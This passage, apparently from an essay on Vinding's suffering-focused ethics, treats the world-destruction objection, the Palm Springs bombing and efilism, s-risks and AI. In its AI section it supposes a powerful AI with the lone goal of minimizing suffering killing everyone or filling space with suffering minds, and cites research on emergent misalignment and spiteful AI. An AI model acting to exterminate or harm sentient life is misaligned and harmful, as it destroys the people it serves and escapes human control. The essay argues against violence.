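His ninth chapter defends firm principles more generally. People find it easier to trust someone who won't break a promise or hurt them even when a calculation favors it. In studies he cites, most people judged those who follow firm principles to be more moral and better partners than those who weigh consequences case by case. He also quotes Mayerfeld's warning that self-interest can distort even sincere calculations. A strong inhibition protects people from acting on such mistakes, and Mayerfeld thinks this may matter even more for political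 groups than for individuals.

Knutsson doubts that replies of this kind answer the world-destruction objection, and he makes three points against them:

- A rule about how to decide doesn't change the theory's standard of right action. If killing everyone would in fact lead to the least suffering, negative utilitarianism still implies that it would be right, even if a person with the best possible character would never do it.
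- The best rules and dispositions vary between people and over time. If killing everyone could ever be right, it might be best for at least one person, such as a head of state, to be prepared to do it.
- If people should sometimes calculate, a choice with enormous stakes is a strong candidate for such an occasion.

The first point is correct, but Vinding has already conceded its theoretical part by accepting that pressing the button would be right. He uses the side-constraint to answer a practical question. The other two points are more serious, because they give some reason to doubt that the constraint holds even in practice.

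Mayerfeld's warning gives Vinding a partial answer to them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one situation in a million is a real exception to the rule, and that people mistake one situation in a thousand for an exception. A million situations would then contain one real exception and about a thousand false alarms. Anyone who felt sure they had found an exception would almost certainly be wrong, and a rule without exceptions would work better unless the one real case outweighed all the mistakes combined. High stakes call for more caution here, since they also make mistakes worse. But this is still an argument about what usually works, so it can't guarantee that no real exception will arise.

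Ajantaival makes the rule stricter by recommending "pragmatically absolute nonviolence". He argues that people easily persuade themselves that their circumstances are exceptional, so they should make principles such as respect for life and non-aggression part of who they are. He adds that weakening these principles would make the worst futures more likely. This helps answer Knutsson's example of the head of state, because a powerful person willing to make an exception would weaken the rule for everyone else. But "pragmatically" means that the rule is absolute only as a guide to conduct. Its justification is still that it reduces suffering, so Knutsson's first point applies here too.

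For the same reason, neither rule protects potential victims in the way Mayerfeld's respect for persons does. On his view, killing them would wrong them even if it achieved its aim. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding suggests a further support that doesn't depend so directly on calculation. When nobody can tell what an act will lead to in the long run, people can fall back on virtues as a moral safety net. This fits this case well, given how little anyone knows about the distant future. But virtues that apply only when other views give no guidance wouldn't stop somebody who thought the expected value was clear.

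### Murder and healthcare

Ord also applies the objection to individual deaths. If the average human life has negative value, as he says many negative utilitarians believe, then other things being equal it would be good if people were murdered or if one's mother died. He doubts that grief could change this, because a mother who dies now is spared all her future suffering, and her family would grieve almost as much if she died later. Even if side effects always made murder bad overall, he argues, a negative utilitarian would still have to believe that it was great for the victim. Ord adds that, on this view, the best healthcare system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives, so we should copy failed states instead of France or Germany.

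Vinding replies that early death is generally very bad even if only suffering counts. It usually causes more grief than a later death. In one study, parents who had lost a child still had more depressive symptoms and health problems than other parents an average of eighteen years afterward. More importantly, he says, someone who dies early loses the chance to reduce extreme suffering for others. An early death may also leave room for more wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than the person's own life would have.

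The evidence on grief partly answers Ord's claim that a later death would hurt nearly as much, though it concerns children and his example is a mother. The argument about helping others is strongest for people who will actually help, which makes it an uncomfortable basis for objecting to murder. Vinding also concedes in a note that, if we consider only a person's own future, continued life is bad on views that put extreme suffering above everything else, because it risks such suffering. He thinks this has little practical relevance, since people can generally expect to prevent much more suffering by staying alive. He therefore grants part of Ord's point about the victim, but only for these views, and a pluralist can still say that death is bad for the person who dies.

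Ord's healthcare example is less convincing. Doctors relieve pain as well as prolong life, and when a health system collapses, people go through illness, injury and childbirth without medical care. Someone who prioritized extreme suffering would have strong reasons to want working hospitals.

### The Palm Springs bombing

In May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Pozzoli (2025) explains in *Murder of the Universe?* that he followed efilism, an online ideology named after "life" spelled backward, which holds that exterminating all conscious beings is morally desirable. Nobody had previously linked efilism to an ideological attack, though several of its prominent figures had justified or played down violence. A month later Torres (2025) applied R. N. Smart's old objection to the attack,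 arguing in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* that negative utilitarianism underlies efilism and requires its followers to become "world-exploders".

Torres argues that because only the end of all life could completely eliminate suffering, negative utilitarians should bring it about. But negative utilitarianism requires the available act that leads to the least suffering, and trying to eliminate suffering completely may lead to more of it than other acts would. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) distinguishes efilism from antinatalism, the view that having children is morally problematic. Most antinatalists reject violence and rely on persuasion, as Torres acknowledges in the Truthdig essay.

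Vinding's position differs from efilism in both its goal and its methods. Efilists want life to end, whereas he wants extreme suffering to end and would be at least as satisfied if life continued without it. He also says that reducing suffering almost certainly requires a firm commitment to non-violence. Both he and efilists accept that in theory a painless end to life could be better than its continuation. In a footnote on how desire distorts our view of pleasure, Vinding quotes Inmendham, the YouTuber who helped popularize efilism, and calls him a suffering-focused advocate. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) reports that Inmendham denounced the Palm Springs bombing and that the bomber described having mental health problems.

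We can't infer from one attack how often such beliefs lead to violence, or how much they contributed in this case. The attack hurt people and prompted new warnings about negative utilitarianism, which fits Vinding's prediction that violence turns people away from the cause it is meant to serve, but it doesn't test his much larger claim about the distant future. The attack also shows that someone can want all life to end without accepting, or perhaps ever considering, the practical reasons against violence. Anyone who publicly defends the theoretical conclusion therefore has good reason to state the practical prohibition just as plainly, as Vinding does.

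## What does the argument imply for work on risks from advanced AI?

Vinding opposes attempts to end life largely because they could make the worst futures more likely. The same concern leads him to focus on s-risks, discussed in his fourteenth chapter, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. He suspects that people who want to reduce suffering should now mainly be laying the groundwork to prevent them.

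### The case for putting s-risks first

The case is an expected value calculation, so it requires estimates of how much suffering there could be and how likely it is. For the amount, Vinding relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figures for how much life space could support. Vinding concludes that future suffering beyond Earth could be more than ten million times as great as future suffering on Earth. If so, even a one-in-a-million chance of the full amount would mean more than ten times as much expected suffering as could still occur on Earth.

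Numbers like these can make almost any far-fetched catastrophe look urgent. Vinding accepts that s-risks wouldn't deserve priority if their probability were negligible, but he thinks it is well above that, since such a catastrophe would require only large-scale space colonization by a civilization that cares too little about suffering. People are already planning to settle Mars, and humanity already runs factory farms. He doesn't claim that such a catastrophe is the most likely outcome.

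An s-risk could also come about in many ways. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some large project, suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose, and suffering that arises without anyone's intervention, as among wild animals. If there were ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

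The total depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all ten opened or closed together, it would be only 1%. Vinding says the routes have little to do with each other, but most of them seem to depend on a civilization not caring enough about suffering. If so, the true figure would lie between 1% and the total for independent routes. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, guesses that futures worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, but adds that it is hard to know because so few people have studied the question.

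The scale also depends on civilization lasting long enough to spread. With a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, civilization would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. Getting through this century therefore doesn't secure an enormous future, good or bad, unless the yearly risk falls and stays low. Settling many planets might lower that risk, since one disaster could no longer kill everyone. But the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whom Vinding quotes, expects expansion to bring perpetual conflict and make extinction more likely. Vinding adds that this insecurity could encourage AI arms races, and that expansion could increase both the risk of extinction and the expected amount of suffering.

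Even a space colonization that went well by most standards would raise what Vinding calls the astronomical atrocity problem. Suppose it produced 10^32 extremely happy people and 10^24 people whose lives were full of extreme suffering. There would be 100 million happy people for each miserable one, but the miserable would outnumber everyone alive today by more than a hundred trillion to one. A classical utilitarian has to accept that the happy lives could justify the miserable ones if the happiness is great enough, while someone who believes in lexical thresholds can reject this.

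Vinding also describes a less obvious reason to answer no. Each additional happy life might add a little less value than the last, while each additional life of suffering is as bad as the one before. Happiness might then outweigh suffering on Earth but not across a galaxy. People can care about s-risks without settling this, because in some of these futures suffering would far exceed happiness on any measure, and a classical utilitarian would want to prevent those too.

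### Extinction by AI is not the button

Knutsson argues that extinction caused by AI would probably differ from the thought experiment, in which everyone dies and all suffering stops. He considers artificial general intelligence, which is AI at least as intelligent as humans in a wide range of areas. He quotes Brian Tomasik, a writer on future suffering, who calls it the only known technology "highly likely to cause all-out human extinction". But an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterward. It might expand into space to get more resources for its goals, creating vast numbers of sentient beings in the process. Knutsson therefore thinks that even a negative utilitarian should not expect killing everyone with such an AI to be the right act.

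He allows that someone might one day be confident enough about an AI's values for this to change. That possibility is a problem for Vinding's practical defense, which assumes that an attempt to end life would probably fail. This is likely true of a human group, but an AI far more capable than any human might succeed. If its designers had given it the single goal of minimizing suffering, it would be a real version of R. N. Smart's imaginary benevolent world-exploder. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) lists the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the dangers of uncontrolled AI.

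Such an AI might also act beyond Earth. Vinding points out that we could never be certain that suffering would not return. In the theoretical limit, he says, minimizing suffering seems to require using every available resource in the universe to find and carry out the best ways of reducing it. People who share his stronger views would therefore be unwise to give a powerful system the aim of minimizing suffering without a firm rule against killing. The rule could not depend on the AI's estimate that killing would backfire, because the AI might correctly conclude that it would not.

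Since extinction and astronomical suffering can come apart, preventing one doesn't necessarily prevent the other:

| Possible future | Human extinction? | Astronomical suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and creates no sentient beings | Yes | No, unless others cause it |
| AI kills everyone, then fills space with suffering minds | Yes | Yes |
| Humans control AI and take something like factory farming into space | No | Yes |
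| Humans control AI and take suffering seriously | No | Probably not |

Someone who wants to prevent extinction by AI will mainly want humans to stay in control of it, but preventing s-risks also depends on what humans would do with that control. Leighton and Veldran warn that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in our moral blind spots, including our treatment of animals.

In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) concludes that it is about equally urgent to avoid horrific futures under AI control and under human control. He cites Tomasik, who gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. This is one person's guess, and a figure so close to 50% mostly reflects how little anyone knows. But it does count against the assumption that human control would obviously be much better for reducing suffering.

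Vinding doubts that campaigning for a pause in AI development is among the best ways to reduce future suffering, though he doesn't oppose it. He is very uncertain whether a realistic pause would help overall, and he expects more from work aimed directly at preventing the worst outcomes. A pause could, however, give people time to do that work.

### Would humanity's survival add to suffering?

Vinding's eighth and fourteenth chapters are in tension. In the eighth, one of his reasons against trying to end civilization is that nobody knows whether its survival would increase suffering. In the fourteenth, he says space colonization is "probably very bad in expectation" on views that put suffering first. If humanity's survival makes colonization more likely, it seems that survival is probably bad on those views too.

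The two claims are consistent if they make different comparisons. Colonization could be much worse than an empty galaxy even if human colonization is no worse than what would happen without us. Suppose that if humans died out, another civilization would colonize the same region with probability *p*, and would then cause *x* times as much suffering as we would have. Our survival then reduces expected suffering only if *p* times *x* is more than 1. The other civilization would have to cause more than about 1.43 times as much suffering as us if *p* is 70%, and more than ten times as much if *p* is 10%.

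The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* cites estimates from the researcher Lukas Finnveden of how much of the universe other civilizations would colonize without us. The estimates depend on a disputed principle for reasoning from our own existence, which favors theories on which civilizations are common. On these assumptions, other civilizations would already have colonized 95% of the universe we could reach by the time we got there. Without human expansion, they would eventually take about 70% of the remaining 5% and leave the rest empty. Human expansion would therefore replace other colonizers in about 3.5% of the reachable universe and fill about 1.5% that would otherwise be empty. Whether this was good or bad would depend mostly on how we compared with the civilizations we replaced.

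Nobody knows how humans compare with other space-faring civilizations. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* lists arguments on both sides, such as that humans are unusually compassionate among Earth's animals and that humans are likely to be biased in their own favor, but finds no in-depth study of the question. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Vinding co-founded, treats humanity as roughly average for lack of better information, and still thinks we would probably cause more suffering than we would prevent. On that estimate, the uncertainty in the eighth chapter gives little reason not to destroy civilization, and the case against doing so depends mostly on the backfire argument.

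Vinding's argument may work without settling which future is better, because even a slight backfire outweighs the expected gain from an attempt to destroy the world that will almost certainly fail. If other civilizations would cause 70% of the suffering anyway, success would prevent only 30% as much, and a backfire 70% smaller would be enough to outweigh the expected gain. Doubts about replacement therefore still help his argument, even if they don't settle the question.

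The backfire argument has a different gap. It only concerns trying to end life, so it gives no reason to help prevent extinction. A person could accept everything Vinding says about non-violence and cooperation, hurt nobody, and still think it better not to work on asteroid defense. His fourteenth chapter makes that a natural position, and many people who would never call him a world-destroyer might still find it troubling.

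### Is preventing extinction good in expectation?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people should help prevent extinction. They expect our descendants to hold values we would endorse on reflection and to have far better means of acting on them. For readers who prioritize reducing suffering, they add that other civilizations might colonize space in worse ways, and that our descendants might rescue suffering beings elsewhere. They also think measures against extinction tend to prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage countries to cooperate.

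The argument about other civilizations has to pass the test above, and so far nobody can show that it does. The argument about rescue depends heavily on a guess about motives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposite ones. With a ratio of 10 to 1 and their other assumptions unchanged, their estimate implies that survival would create more suffering than it relieved. Good intentions might not be enough either, since agents who saw spreading life as a kindness could also multiply extreme suffering.

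Their point about cooperation is stronger, because reducing conflict would be good whether or not humanity's survival is good. But anyone who mainly wants cooperation can promote it directly. They also accept that their point about smaller catastrophes doesn't apply to work on aligning AI. A pandemic or a nuclear war is much more likely to leave a damaged civilization than to kill everyone, so preventing one has benefits besides avoiding extinction. The case for aligning AI depends more on whether a human-controlled future would be better than an AI-controlled one.

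In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor conclude that people who put suffering first should deal with s-risks before extinction risks. They argue that preventing extinction makes a future more likely but often does little to improve it. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, goes further and finds moral problems with various measures meant to prevent extinction and ensure that the future contains positive value.

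For a classical utilitarian who expects the future to be mostly happy, Brauner and Grosse-Holz still have the better argument. On Vinding's stronger views, the answer is unclear and probably leans the other way. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that people with many different values can avoid much of the dispute by working to improve the quality of the future. Better values and more cooperation would make a human civilization less likely to cause astronomical suffering, and more likely to prevent it if others would have done worse.

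### What to work on

Vinding recommends more research on s-risks, done with humility because so much of it is speculative. He also recommends cooperation, because a broad coalition could bring far more resources to the task than a small group with unusual values. Above all, he favors spreading concern for suffering, which would help in both the near and distant future and leave behind a community able to change its plans as it learned more.

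He also thinks that avoiding terrible futures is probably easier than creating an ideal one, because an ideal future would require getting many things right at once, while there may be several ways to avoid a whole class of disasters. The work is also neglected. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks.

Vinding warns against dogmatic opposition to space colonization. If campaigners persuaded only the more compassionate groups to stay on Earth, less compassionate ones would have space to themselves. Similarly, if the AI developers who cared most about suffering quit, the others might continue.

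Advances in AI have made some of this work more concrete. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on examples of narrow bad behavior starts acting maliciously in unrelated situations. The group worries about malicious AI characters because a system that aimed to cause suffering could cause far more of it than an indifferent one. It has helped develop a training technique that can prevent emergent misalignment, and has studied whether training AI on zero-sum games makes it spiteful.

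It also works on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before, however the bargaining turns out. For example, two AI systems might agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if their negotiations failed. The group planned to turn this idea into specific requests to AI companies in 2026.

Vinding has generally emphasized values and institutions more than the design of AI systems. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, he defends broad investments of this kind, such as building a movement and saving money to spend later. He also doubts that AI will transform society suddenly, citing trends in computer hardware and economic growth. AI has since advanced much faster than those hardware trends suggested, which weakens the case for plans that take decades to produce results. But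 this faster progress doesn't show that values matter less, since the people now building and governing AI systems have values too.

Technical work can also backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that many intuitive approaches could make s-risks worse, and that some efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine such improvements. It is therefore developing ways to judge when interventions, including its own, are safe to carry out. Some critics go further and conclude that nobody can tell whether any action will reduce suffering in the long run. Vinding remains skeptical of that claim, but if it were true, it would undermine the expected value case for s-risk work as well as the case for preventing extinction.
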